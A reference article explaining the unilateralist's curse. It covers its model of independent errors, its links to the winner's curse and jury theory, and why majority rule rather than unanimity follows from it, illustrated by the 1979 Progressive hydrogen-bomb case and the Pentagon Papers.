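# The unilateralist's curse as a reason to seek agreement before disclosing information

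## What the unilateralist's curse is

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take an action too often when any one of many well-meaning members can decide alone to take it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) introduced it in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* with an invented case. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a variant of the virus that spreads through the air, and they must decide whether to publish. Publication could give somebody a devastating biological weapon, but it could also help people develop defences against one. Most of the scientists think the risk is too great. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The majority's objections have no effect because the scientists have no way to stop a colleague from talking.

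The scientists in the story all want what is best for the world, but none of them knows what publication would do. Each has to estimate its value, and the estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose, for example, that publishing would do harm, with a true value of −1, and that five scientists estimate its value at −2.5, −1.5, −1, −0.5 and +0.5. The average estimate is correct, and four of the five would keep quiet, but the fifth expects a small benefit and publishes. Because one publication is enough to release the information, the outcome for the whole group depends on the highest estimate.

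Adding people makes this worse. With fifty scientists, there are more chances for one to overestimate the value of publishing by enough to go ahead, whatever the other forty-nine believe. Underestimates don't compensate for this, because if publishing were a good idea and one or two over-cautious members held back, somebody else would very probably publish anyway. By contrast, Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result in the theory of voting, shows that majority decisions become more reliable as groups grow. Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as the obverse of that theorem, because the average estimate tends toward the truth as the group grows, while the highest estimate tends to move further above it.

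The argument doesn't depend on the scientist in the HIV story being vain or reckless. In the model, all agents act for the common good and disagree only about what would serve it. They don't need a bias toward acting either, since their errors are equally likely in both directions. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the same work, also considers a group whose members all lean toward caution. Their caution may happen to offset the curse, but as long as large mistakes remain possible, a big enough group will still contain someone who makes one. So a person who means well and has thought carefully can still be the outlier.

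The argument requires disagreement that comes from independent errors, meaning that one person's mistakes of judgement are unrelated to another's. Five scientists who all based their view on the same risk assessment would tend to be wrong together, and a sixth who had also relied on it would add little to the danger.

### The winner's curse

The idea comes from auction theory. In 1983 Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8.00, to twelve classes of business students at Boston University. The highest bidder received the value of the jar's contents. According to Futility Closet's *The Winner's Curse* (2015), the students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, about $2 more than the jar was worth. The highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the value, even when the group's average estimate is too low.

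Professionals have made the same mistake with far more money at stake. The economists Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, trace the discovery of the winner's curse to engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who noticed that the drilling sites it won at auction usually held less oil than they had expected. This could have happened even if the company's geologists were not too hopeful in general, because it won only where it had bid highest, and those were the sites its geologists happened to be most hopeful about. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, credits three of the engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, with the first published discussion, in 1971.

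Robert Wilson, who shared the 2020 Nobel prize in economics for work on auctions, showed that rational bidders guard against this by offering less than their best estimate of an item's value. Sharing their estimates would help them even more. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) uses dealers bidding on a raw diamond to show why they don't. Each dealer could judge the stone better after seeing the others' estimates, but each prefers to keep their own private.

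Bostrom and colleagues kept the structure of the auction problem but changed the motive. A bidder wants the jar if it is worth more to her than she pays, whereas a scientist in the HIV group wants publication only if it is good for everyone. The problem remains because the person with the highest estimate still determines the outcome. But while an overpaying bidder loses her own money, an over-optimistic scientist harms people who had no part in the decision.

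### Acting alone and blocking alone

A unilateralist situation is one in which each member of a group can carry out, or block, an action whatever the others think. The stakes can range from trivial to global. In one hypothetical case, a sports team plans a surprise party for its coach, until one player decides it would be more fun to tell him. In another, twenty nations can each cool the earth by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead.

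The words "or block" in that definition cover spoiler cases, the mirror image of the curse, in which any one agent can prevent an action and good actions therefore happen too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from Norse mythology, where the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he stays in the underworld. A modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The mathematics is the same as for the curse, with the sign reversed. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that the most optimistic agent decides when anyone can act, while a requirement for unanimous consent leaves the decision to the most pessimistic.

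The 2016 article's remedy for both situations is the principle of conformity named in its title. Under this principle, agents who act for the common good in a unilateralist situation become less likely to act or block alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. If everyone followed the policy, the group should expect neither a surplus nor a shortage of actions, so the correction can be too large as well as too small. People can apply the principle by talking the matter over, by discounting their own estimate, or by deferring to the group in what they do while keeping their own beliefs, an approach the article calls "comply in action, defy in thought".

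### Where the argument came from and who took it up

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005 to bring together philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and others to study big questions about humanity's prospects. In a parting account of its work, the institute listed the unilateralist's curse among the ideas it helped to start, along with existential risk, information hazards, effective altruism and AI alignment. The university's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from raising funds or hiring from 2020, and later decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

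The argument circulated for several years before a journal published it. Armstrong's 2012 technical report, an addendum to the paper, cites it as still in preparation. The working paper followed in 2013. The journal *Social Epistemology* received the manuscript from Bostrom and colleagues in November 2014, accepted it in June 2015 and put it online on 26 January 2016. The published article omits some doubts that appear in the working paper. There, Bostrom and colleagues admitted that their principle might seem to tell Galileo to heed the Church and drop his work on the heliocentric theory, an implication they called embarrassing. They also worried that the principle could help groups that are already powerful, such as a cartel of mafia bosses, to hold together. The published article mentions neither Galileo nor the mafia, though it still discusses the broader objection that much progress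 has come from people who defied their peers.

Armstrong (2016), a colleague at the institute, published a reply within three months, *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*. He accepted the argument and asked where it makes a practical difference. He thought it often makes little, because institutions already catch the errors of over-optimistic individuals. In his example, a researcher's computer search finds a promising malaria drug and also flags possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on, since drug development has many later stages meant to find such dangers. The curse is more serious where society has no protection ready: against small chances of extreme harm, in poorly regulated fields, and with new technologies. Armstrong thought future artificial intelligence fits all three categories.

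Much of the argument's audience shares that view of AI. The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers in companies, universities and non-profits who try to prevent advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, whether through misuse or because the systems pursue aims nobody intended. Its members often have to decide whether to publish a result that may help one group make a system safer but may also help another build a more dangerous one.

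Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Its online forum, the EA Forum, has a reference entry titled *Unilateralist's curse*. The summary at the top suggests that groups adopt a joint decision procedure, deliberate before acting, or create a norm of deferring to the beliefs or actions of other members. The summary omits the qualification "by just enough", and without it a norm of deference has no obvious limit.

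LessWrong, a public forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence, has hosted corrections to the popular version of the curse. The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* contains a proof that acting on one's own first impression is not an equilibrium. If everyone else behaves that way, a rational agent has reason to do something different, so the curse affects people who don't notice what situation they are in.

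These communities have many members in common. Someone with a worrying result can usually name the colleagues whose opinions should count, and those colleagues can ask to hear about it first. This is less true of the nations and oil companies in the earlier examples.

### Why disclosure is a hard case

Before writing about the curse, Bostrom (2011) named the type of secret that the HIV scientists hold. *Information Hazards* defines an information hazard, or "infohazard", as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. According to Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, many effective altruists and rationalists know the concept and refer to it. The definition covers only risk, and Bostrom left open how such harms compare with the benefits of knowledge, so calling something an information hazard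 does not settle whether anyone should keep quiet about it.

Disclosure is usually impossible to undo. The curse also affects reversible actions, but less severely, as when people waste effort reversing each other's decisions. A method for making HIV airborne cannot be withdrawn once published, and no later stage would catch the mistake, as later stages would catch Armstrong's bad malaria drug. Silence keeps the choice open, since a scientist who says nothing this month can still publish next month. But silence can also do harm, because in the HIV case people who might develop a defence lose that month too. Nor does one person's silence stop someone else from publishing in the meantime.

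The second difficulty affects the most natural remedy for doubting one's own judgement, which is to ask others. As Bostrom and colleagues observe, sharing information may itself be the action in dispute. In a note to the working paper, they return to the HIV experts. Outsiders cannot judge whether the secret should come out without knowing what it is, and telling them would already release it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the experts might get round this by imagining that outsiders knew the secret, and asking whether a majority of those outsiders would want it released in the actual world, where few people know it. This keeps the secret, but it leaves the judgement with the same few experts whose estimates caused the problem.

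Asking for advice in vague terms only partly avoids the risk of spreading dangerous information. Bostrom distinguishes hazardous data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from hazardous ideas, which can be enough for a capable reader even without details. Someone who is asked "should somebody publish a way to make HIV airborne?" learns that a way exists. Each person consulted could also disclose the information, and the curse gets worse as the number of people who could do so grows. Secrecy can also attract attention, since an adversary who discovers it may infer that the idea is valuable.

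People can learn something about others' estimates without asking them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that bidders in an open auction with rising prices learn from seeing when their rivals drop out. Similarly, a scientist learns something about other laboratories' estimates from knowing that several competent ones reached the same result a year ago and published nothing. Usually, though, the scientist cannot tell whether the other laboratories decided against publishing or never found the result.

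Some people in these communities have nevertheless taken the argument as support for a consensus-before-disclosure norm, under which nobody publishes something possibly dangerous until the relevant group agrees. Following such a norm is more demanding than discounting one's own optimism, because it means waiting for others who may lack the facts, may never agree, or may be hard to identify. Does the argument justify asking people to keep silent until their group agrees?

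## How the model works, and why it does not recommend unanimity

In the model behind the curse, each of N agents can take some action alone, such as publishing a result. The action has a true value, V*, which is positive if it would do good and negative if it would do harm. Each agent's estimate equals V* plus an independent error d, which is zero on average, and she acts if her estimate is above zero.

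Suppose the action would do harm. An agent gets this wrong if her error is large enough to push the estimate above zero, which means that d has to exceed −V*. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is smaller than x. Then the probability p that any one agent misjudges the action is:

p = 1 − F(−V*)

The harm stays away only if all N agents avoid the mistake. Each avoids it with probability 1 − p, and because the errors are independent, these probabilities multiply. So the probability P that somebody takes the harmful action is:

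P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with errors from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. If V* is −1, an agent goes wrong when her error exceeds one standard deviation, so p is 15.9%. That gives a P of 49.9% for four agents, 57.8% for five and 96.8% for twenty. (The article says that four agents pass 50%, which is very slightly too high.)

P also depends on the size of the harm. With five agents, it is 84% if V* is −0.5, 11% if V* is −2, and below 1% if V* is −3. The expected damage, which is P times the harm, is greatest when V* is near −1, where the harm is about as large as a typical error. Agents are unlikely to publish something plainly catastrophic. But P depends only on the ratio of harm to error, so in the model an enormous harm is just as likely to be published as a small one if people's errors in estimating it are proportionally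 larger.

### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues work out three ways for agents to follow the principle of conformity.

Agents can pool their information and act on their best joint estimate, which in the model is the average of their estimates. For five agents, averaging cuts the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 0.45. Pooling is the best remedy where agents can use it. But it takes time, the agents may not know who the others are, and they often still disagree after hearing all the facts.

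An agent can also correct her own estimate without talking to anybody, as a careful bidder does in an auction. Her decision makes a difference only if nobody else would publish. She should therefore ask what publication is worth on the assumption that she is the most optimistic member of the group and all the others think it a bad idea. In practice this means raising her threshold from zero to some higher value T. The best T for a group of N is the one that maximises:

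∫ V · f(V) · [1 − (1 − F(V − T))^N] dV

Here f(V) describes how likely each value was before anybody studied the question, and the square bracket is the probability that at least one agent's estimate exceeds T. If f is also a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. So an agent in a group of four should publish only if the estimated benefit is at least as large as a typical error.

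Armstrong proved in 2012 that an agent who cares about the outcome has no reason to abandon such a policy, at least among identical agents who cannot communicate. If all of them follow the best strategy they could share, no single agent can improve the expected outcome by switching. The result is weaker when the strategy involves chance, because one agent can then change her probabilities without making things worse. She therefore has no incentive to keep to the policy either, although the group would lose if everyone changed theirs in the same direction.

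When the evidence is coarse, agents do better to decide partly at random. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues imagine agents who see only a green light or a red one, where green is right 75% of the time. In a large group somebody will almost always see a false green, so each agent should act on green only some of the time. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* calculates that, in a group of fifteen agents whose impressions are 75% accurate, an agent with a favourable impression should publish about 15% of the time. Putting that figure into the post's formulas gives a 43% chance that the group publishes a harmful result and an 18% chance that it suppresses a good one. If the agents simply followed their impressions, the group would publish the harmful result 99% of the time. A majority vote would fail less than 2% of the time in either direction.

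The remaining remedy is moral deference, or "comply in action, defy in thought", in which agents follow a norm about who decides. To show how simple such a norm can be, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the tallest person able to publish should decide alone. They don't expect anybody to adopt this rule, but it would remove the curse because height has nothing to do with optimism, so the group would be no more likely to err than one person. It gives no protection if the tallest person has poor judgement. In the example with fifteen agents, letting the tallest decide would fail 25% of the time, compared with an average of 30% for agents who randomise. Armstrong had noted that assigning different roles to identical agents might improve on the best strategy they could all share.

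The article also proposes more serious norms. One is to defer to existing laws and customs if the curse would disappear once everybody did so. For example, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous content. National laws can only move the problem to the level of countries, where the most permissive one may decide for the rest. Another norm is to promote a majority vote among those who could act, and to accept the result. If a vote is impossible, an agent can imagine one and act only if she thinks a majority would be in favour. This works to the extent that she predicts the others' opinions correctly. It helps somewhat even if everybody overestimates how many people agree with them, provided the optimists realise that they are optimists.

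None of these norms gives each member a veto. The article comes closest to requiring consensus when it describes how American microbiologists agreed in mid-1974 to halt research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) until they had discussed the safety concerns together. In February 1975, the Asilomar Conference reached broad agreement on guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as an example of a group creating a new procedure for itself, then turn to voting as another approach.

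### Majority rule against unanimity rule

The article compares the expected payoffs of six strategies for five agents, and a unanimity rule is not among them. Majority rule yields almost as high a payoff as agents would get if they knew the true value. Having each agent raise their own threshold also does well for a strategy without communication, and letting the tallest agent decide does almost as well.

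Adding it changes the result. The table below gives the chance of each kind of mistake for five agents, first when publication would do harm (V* = −1) and then when it would do an equal amount of good (V* = +1). The percentages were calculated for this reference using the article's assumptions, because the article itself plots only payoffs.

| How the group decides | Harmful result comes out | Good result stays secret |
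|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish on their own estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Each agent raises her threshold to 1.13, the best value for five | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| The tallest decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Agents average their estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority rule (three of five) | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| Unanimity rule (five of five) | 0.01% | 57.8% |

Majority rule cuts the probability of a harmful release from 57.8% to 3.1%. Requiring unanimity removes nearly all of the remaining 3.1%, but the group then suppresses a good result 57.8% of the time, exactly as often as the uncorrected group released a harmful one. Under the same rule, twenty agents would suppress a good result 96.8% of the time.

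A consensus-before-disclosure norm is therefore a spoiler case, in which the decision falls to the person with the lowest estimate, who is as likely to be mistaken as the person with the highest. The principle of conformity also applies to blocking, so a scientist who can block publication alone has the same duty to doubt herself as one who can publish alone. She should estimate the value of publication on the assumption that she is the most pessimistic member and everyone else is in favour. With five agents, she should object only if her estimate is below −1.13, which mirrors the correction in the table. If everybody did this, a unanimity rule would suppress good results only 8.0% of the time and let harmful ones through 5.1% of the time. A veto could therefore be acceptable under the model if its holders used it with restraint, but people who cite the curse to argue for consensus tend to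 ask for restraint only from those who want to disclose.

Economists described the same trade-off long before the curse was named. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compared organisations in which any one member can approve a project with organisations in which every level must approve it. The first kind accepts more bad projects, and the second rejects more good ones. The paper also showed that a mix of the two can outperform either. Suppose four laboratories hold the same result and each can publish it. If one person decides in each laboratory, a harmful result is published 49.9% of the time. If each laboratory requires two of its own members to agree, the figure falls to 9.7%, and a good result stays secret less than 1% of the time. Requiring all eight people to agree would suppress the good result 75% of the time. A second opinion within each laboratory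 therefore prevents most of the harmful releases without anyone having to consult the whole field.

### When people share their mistakes

All these figures assume independent errors. If all five scientists make the same error, their opinions carry no more information than one scientist's, and requiring agreement adds no protection. Every rule in the table then releases a harmful result 15.9% of the time and suppresses a good one equally often, except the raised threshold, which releases fewer harmful results but suppresses a good one more than half the time.

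Most real groups are somewhere in between. Suppose that half of the variance in each person's error is common to all five and the rest is their own. A harmful result is then published 41% of the time if anyone may publish, 11% under majority rule and 1.5% under unanimity, but unanimity also suppresses a good result 41% of the time. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also weaken the main remedy for it. *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2009) finds a similar pattern more generally. At a certain voting quota, correlation between votes makes no difference to accuracy. Correlation makes less strict rules less accurate and stricter rules more accurate. This favours stricter rules somewhat, though only because the members have less to add to one another's judgement.

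People can also agree for reasons other than the evidence. *When Consensus Acquits* examines courts that may have been captured. A captured court is hardest to distinguish from an honest one when the verdict is unanimous, so a unanimous conviction deserves less trust than one with a dissenter. The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted defendants when every judge voted to convict. A research community can have a milder version of this problem without being corrupt. If nine people oppose publication because they all trust the same senior colleague, a tenth who disagrees should count their opposition as one opinion.

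### When a stricter rule makes sense

The table treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Few people would say that about airborne HIV, where a wrong release could kill millions and wrong silence would probably cost much less. This is the best argument for demanding more than a majority, and Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, show how much more. Their answer depends on a ratio, which they call β:

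β = (share of bad projects × loss from each) / (share of good projects × gain from each)

If β is 1 and people are equally prone to both kinds of error, majority rule is best. A higher β calls for a stricter rule. For the five agents above, who each err 15.9% of the time, the formula gives majority rule for β up to 5.3, four votes of five for β between 5.3 and 149, and unanimity for β above 149.

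These numbers follow from each agent being right 84.1% of the time and wrong 15.9% of the time. Every favourable opinion therefore multiplies the odds that publication is good by 5.3, and every unfavourable one divides them by 5.3. Opposing opinions cancel, so only the margin matters. A vote of three to two multiplies the odds by 5.3, and a vote of four to one multiplies them by 149. Five favourable opinions multiply them by about 4,200, so if β exceeds that, the group should stay silent even when all five agents want to publish.

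High stakes can therefore justify a unanimity rule in a small group, but the case weakens quickly as the group grows. With a β of 100, a group of five needs four votes, while a group of twenty-one needs only twelve. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that when both kinds of error are equally likely, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as the committee grows. Supporters of a consensus norm who want a whole research community to agree before anybody publishes are therefore asking for unanimity in a large group, where it performs worst.

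The calculation uses an error rate of 15.9% however large the harm becomes. Enormous dangers may be easier to spot than small ones, in which case the group needs less protection. They may also be harder to spot, since nobody has experience of such events. Members will also disagree about β. Someone who thinks the harm would be a thousand times the benefit will want a veto, while a colleague who thinks they are about equal will see no need for one.

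Irreversibility also raises β. If a scientist can still publish next month, wrongly staying silent today only delays the benefit by a month. If that delay would lose a tenth of the benefit, the gain from publishing now is a tenth as large and β is ten times higher, which is enough to move the five agents from majority rule to four out of five. But this works only if somebody will reconsider next month. A norm of waiting for consensus has no deadline, so the delay can go on until the full benefit is gone. *On the Optimal Majority Rule* models a committee that considers one proposal after another until enough members approve one. In large committees, unanimity causes excessive delay, while too weak a majority requirement lets poor proposals through.

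### How people behave under these rules

The unanimity figures also assume that people report what they think. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows why they may not. A juror under a unanimity rule knows that her vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. If they do, they have probably seen good evidence of guilt, so she has reason to vote to convict even when her own evidence suggests innocence. If every juror reasons like this, unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person. In the HIV group, each scientist with a doubt could approve publication, assuming that four colleagues wouldn't have approved something dangerous.

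Experimental subjects behave this way to some extent. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three or six people acting as juries, under either majority rule or unanimity. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory fitted individual behaviour well but group decisions less well.

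Unanimity also has a theoretical defence. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) extends the model to allow for mistrials and for communication among jurors. Under certain conditions, jurors then have reason to vote honestly, and unanimity outperforms every other rule. Communication helps a group of scientists in the same way, but the mistrial is harder to apply to them. A hung jury favours neither side because the court can try the case again, whereas if scientists cannot agree under a consensus norm, the result stays secret, as the objectors wanted.

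There seems to be no published experiment on the unilateralist's curse. The nearest evidence on whether people raise their thresholds comes from laboratory bidding experiments that Holt and Sherman reported in 1994. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces the average bids. Where winning tended to mean overpaying, people bid 3.78 on average, although the theoretical optimum was about 3.00. In a design that led people to bid too low instead, they bid 0.74 when the optimum was about 1.00. In a design that encouraged neither error, they bid 2.03, almost exactly the optimum. So people could value the item fairly well, but they did not allow for what they could infer about it from winning.

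Experience may correct this. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues that found impressively rational bidding by firms in American federal auctions. But an oil company bids often and eventually learns what was under the ground. A scientist may face only one dangerous result in her career and never find out what would have happened if she had chosen differently, so she is probably more like the laboratory subjects than the oil companies.

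### How many agents there are, and who should vote

An agent who adjusts her own threshold needs to know N, and often she has no idea what it is. If each of five scientists wrongly thinks she alone has the result, none of them raises her threshold, and at least one of them discloses a harmful result 57.8% of the time. If a scientist is alone but believes there are four others, she raises her threshold to 1.13 and withholds a good result 55% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in the working paper that the model can include uncertainty about N but would become far more complex. Voting avoids this calculation, but somebody still has to decide whom to ask.

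The obvious voters are the people who could take the action, since they are often easy to identify, but they may not be a fair sample. Suppose twenty laboratories could have made the airborne virus, and fifteen never tried because they thought it too dangerous. If three of the other five now favour publication, they are a majority of those able to publish but only three of the original twenty. Millions of other people may be affected and have no vote. Adding them could reverse the outcome in either direction. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to the papers, but perhaps not one among the American public.

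A group may also have reason to exclude some parties from its vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that can each carry out the same climate project. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. The four may reasonably exclude it, because it would influence what they do without giving up anything itself.

The model assumes that there is one true value, V*, and that everyone is trying to estimate it, but people can also disagree without anyone being in error. Two scientists may agree on every consequence of publication and still disagree about how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a likely medical benefit. Averaging their views would then not bring them closer to a fact, though majority rule may still be a reasonable way to settle the matter. Schmitz and Tröger (2010) found that when a group chooses between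 two options and its members' preferences are unrelated to one another, majority rule gives members the best expected result of any workable rule that treats them alike. If preferences are correlated, another rule can sometimes be better for everybody.

When the disagreement does concern facts, some members will judge them better than others. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, Shapley and Grofman showed that if votes are independent and both options are initially equally likely to be right, the most accurate rule weights each member by the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is now the probability that the member is right. Someone who is right 84% of the time should therefore count about four times as much as someone who is right 60% of the time, but under a unanimity rule either of them can stop publication alone.

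## The hydrogen bomb article and the Pentagon Papers

In November 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly with a circulation of around 40,000, published "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Bostrom and colleagues use the article as their first historical example of the curse. In their account, perhaps four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked and had each decided to keep it secret, but the magazine's staff pieced it together and chose to publish it.

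The editors believed that secrecy fuelled the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a small security elite. They accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to get the bomb, but thought the benefit of breaking the secrecy outweighed that risk. The government sued to stop them. The judge's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) quotes the editor, Erwin Knoll, as "totally convinced" that publication would benefit the United States, because he thought the country's security depended on informed public debate. At least by their own account, the editors fit the model's description of a well-meaning agent.

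### Who could have disclosed the secret

The number of others who could have done the same is uncertain. Bostrom and colleagues count four governments, while Warren counted five countries with a hydrogen bomb. Each of these governments employed scientists who knew the design and could have leaked it. The magazine's experts thought the group was much larger. In sworn statements that the magazine printed as *The United States vs. The Progressive*, they argued that many competent scientists, in America or abroad, could work out the secret from public documents. The physicist Hans Bethe, testifying for the government, replied that the ideas were not in the public literature, and that he believed scientists outside the government's weapons programmes did not know them.

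Some evidence supported each view. Howard Morland, the freelance writer who wrote the article, had no security clearance and had taken only five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He put the design together in six months, partly by visiting weapons plants and interviewing employees, with official permission. But George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design, and none had managed it.

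If many people could work out the secret, as the experts argued, publishing it would do less harm, which helped the magazine's case. But the curse also grows with the number of people who could publish, so each of them would have more reason to doubt a favourable estimate of the value of publishing.

The governments' silence could have been a warning to Knoll. Suppose it reflected four independent judgements that disclosure would harm the world, each with the 15.9% error rate used earlier. Starting from even odds, weighing those four judgements against Knoll's favourable one would give odds of 149 to 1 that publication was a mistake. With five governments, the odds would be about 790 to 1. But a government has reason to hide the design of its most powerful weapon whether or not disclosure would harm everyone else, so its silence is only weak evidence that disclosure would harm the world.

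The editors had better evidence from people who had read the article. One of their reviewers passed a draft to Rathjens, who telephoned the editors and urged them not to publish. When they dismissed his advice, he sent the draft to the Department of Energy. The editors later sent the department a final draft, asking it to check the technical accuracy. Officials asked them not to publish the secret parts and offered to help rewrite those parts so that the rest could appear. The editors refused. They had shared their information, which is the first remedy the 2016 article recommends, but the disagreement remained.

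### The court case and what followed

The government sued in March 1979. After reading the statements from both sides, Warren concluded that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions" on the case. He considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him but decided that it would only give him more opinions.

Warren decided the case by comparing the two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, which would be irreversible. He called this the "disparity of risk". It resembles the ratio β in Sah and Stiglitz's work on committees, which also supports more caution when one mistake is worse than the other. But β weighs each loss by its probability, and Warren gave no probability for the war. He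 doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would still need a large industry and skilled scientists to build a hydrogen bomb, but he found that it might help a medium-sized nation build one sooner.

Warren also found no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear secrecy, and the government wanted only those details removed. The model does not include the option of publishing the article without them, because its agents can only act or refrain. An editor who has that option should estimate the value of the details separately, and here they seem to have added much less to the debate than to the risk. Knoll and Morland would have disagreed, since they wanted to show that the secrecy did not work, and the details were their proof.

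Before ruling, Warren offered both sides ten days of mediation. Each side would nominate weapons scientists and media representatives, and he would choose two of each, with a respected lawyer or retired judge as chair. Bostrom and colleagues raise the problem that outsiders cannot judge a secret without learning it. The panel would have avoided this problem because all five members would have received security clearance. According to a newspaper report from that week, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a last-minute plea for voluntary censorship failed, and Warren issued the injunction.

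The injunction kept the magazine from publishing the article for six months, but other people began to publish the information. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained in a letter to a senator that the government's court statements had tacitly confirmed that Morland was substantially right. A student newspaper in California printed the letter in June. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed another letter, by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby and had worked out his own design. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* reports that the government gave up after other newspapers published the information, and Morland's article appeared in November.

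This resembles the curse in that stopping one publisher left all the others free, but the others were not acting independently. The lawsuit had drawn attention to the secret, and readers had learned from the government's statements which version of it to believe. Without the case, Hansen might have kept his design as a hobby.

The article's consequences are still unclear. It is disputed whether any country has developed a hydrogen bomb since 1979, and there is no good evidence that the article helped one to do so. Morland believes it contributed to a wave of anti-nuclear activism that led, among other things, to the closure of a weapons plant near Denver. Bostrom and colleagues wrote in 2013 that it was perhaps too soon to say whether publication was wrong, and repeated the point in 2016. The absence of a disaster doesn't settle the question, because even if the article had added a one-in-a-hundred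 chance of catastrophe, we would probably still have seen none.

### Ellsberg's imagined vote

Daniel Ellsberg told Morland that he thought nuclear weapon designs should stay secret. Eight years earlier, Ellsberg had leaked the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decision-making in Vietnam. The Supreme Court voted six to three against stopping newspapers from publishing them. Warren thought the two cases were very different. The papers described events three to twenty years old, and he thought the government had shown little danger in publishing them beyond embarrassment. The hydrogen bomb article also came under a specific law against revealing nuclear weapons data.

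Ellsberg is a difficult case for the principle of conformity because many people now admire him for leaking the Pentagon Papers. If he had followed the norm of imagining a vote among everyone able to act, the voters would have been the officials with clearance to read the papers. Bostrom and colleagues presume that most of these officials did not think a leak would serve the common good, so he would have had to keep silent.

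Nobody took such a vote, and the officials' silence is poor evidence of how they would have voted. An official could think the public should see the papers but stay silent for fear of prison or out of loyalty to colleagues. The norm depends on what people believe, but Ellsberg could mostly see only what they did, so he might have counted frightened supporters as opponents.

Ellsberg could also have followed the principle without a vote, by raising his own threshold, and still leaked the papers if he expected a large enough benefit. The imagined vote doesn't allow this, because it counts how many people approve and ignores how strongly they feel. The objection from Ellsberg's case is therefore strongest against the voting norm.

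### Can outsiders join the vote?

Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include people who had no access to the Pentagon Papers. If many of them would have voted for the leak, Ellsberg could have gone ahead without breaking the principle.

A leaker can choose whichever electorate agrees with him. Ellsberg could choose the American public, Knoll could choose opponents of nuclear weapons, and the officials guarding each secret could choose themselves. A principle that allows this would not restrain anybody. In the model with five agents, if each agent imagines an electorate that shares his own view, a harmful disclosure happens 57.8% of the time, the same as without the principle.

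A rule chosen in advance would prevent some of this. The 2016 article mentions two possibilities, which are to count everyone the action affects or everyone competent to judge it. These can give different answers in the same case. The people affected by the Pentagon Papers would include American soldiers, their families and the people of Vietnam, and a majority of them could easily have favoured release. A test of competence would bring back many of the officials, who knew a great deal about the war. On the hydrogen bomb, a vote of competent people might well have gone against the magazine. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, had urged the editors to recognise the damage the article could do. A vote of everyone affected would include most of the world, and nobody knows how it would have gone.

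The officials in Ellsberg's case also had a personal interest in keeping the papers secret, because the papers described decisions that they and their colleagues had made. That is a reason to exclude them however they would vote. The hydrogen bomb design did not expose anyone's conduct, so a rule that excludes people from votes about their own record would help Ellsberg more than Knoll.

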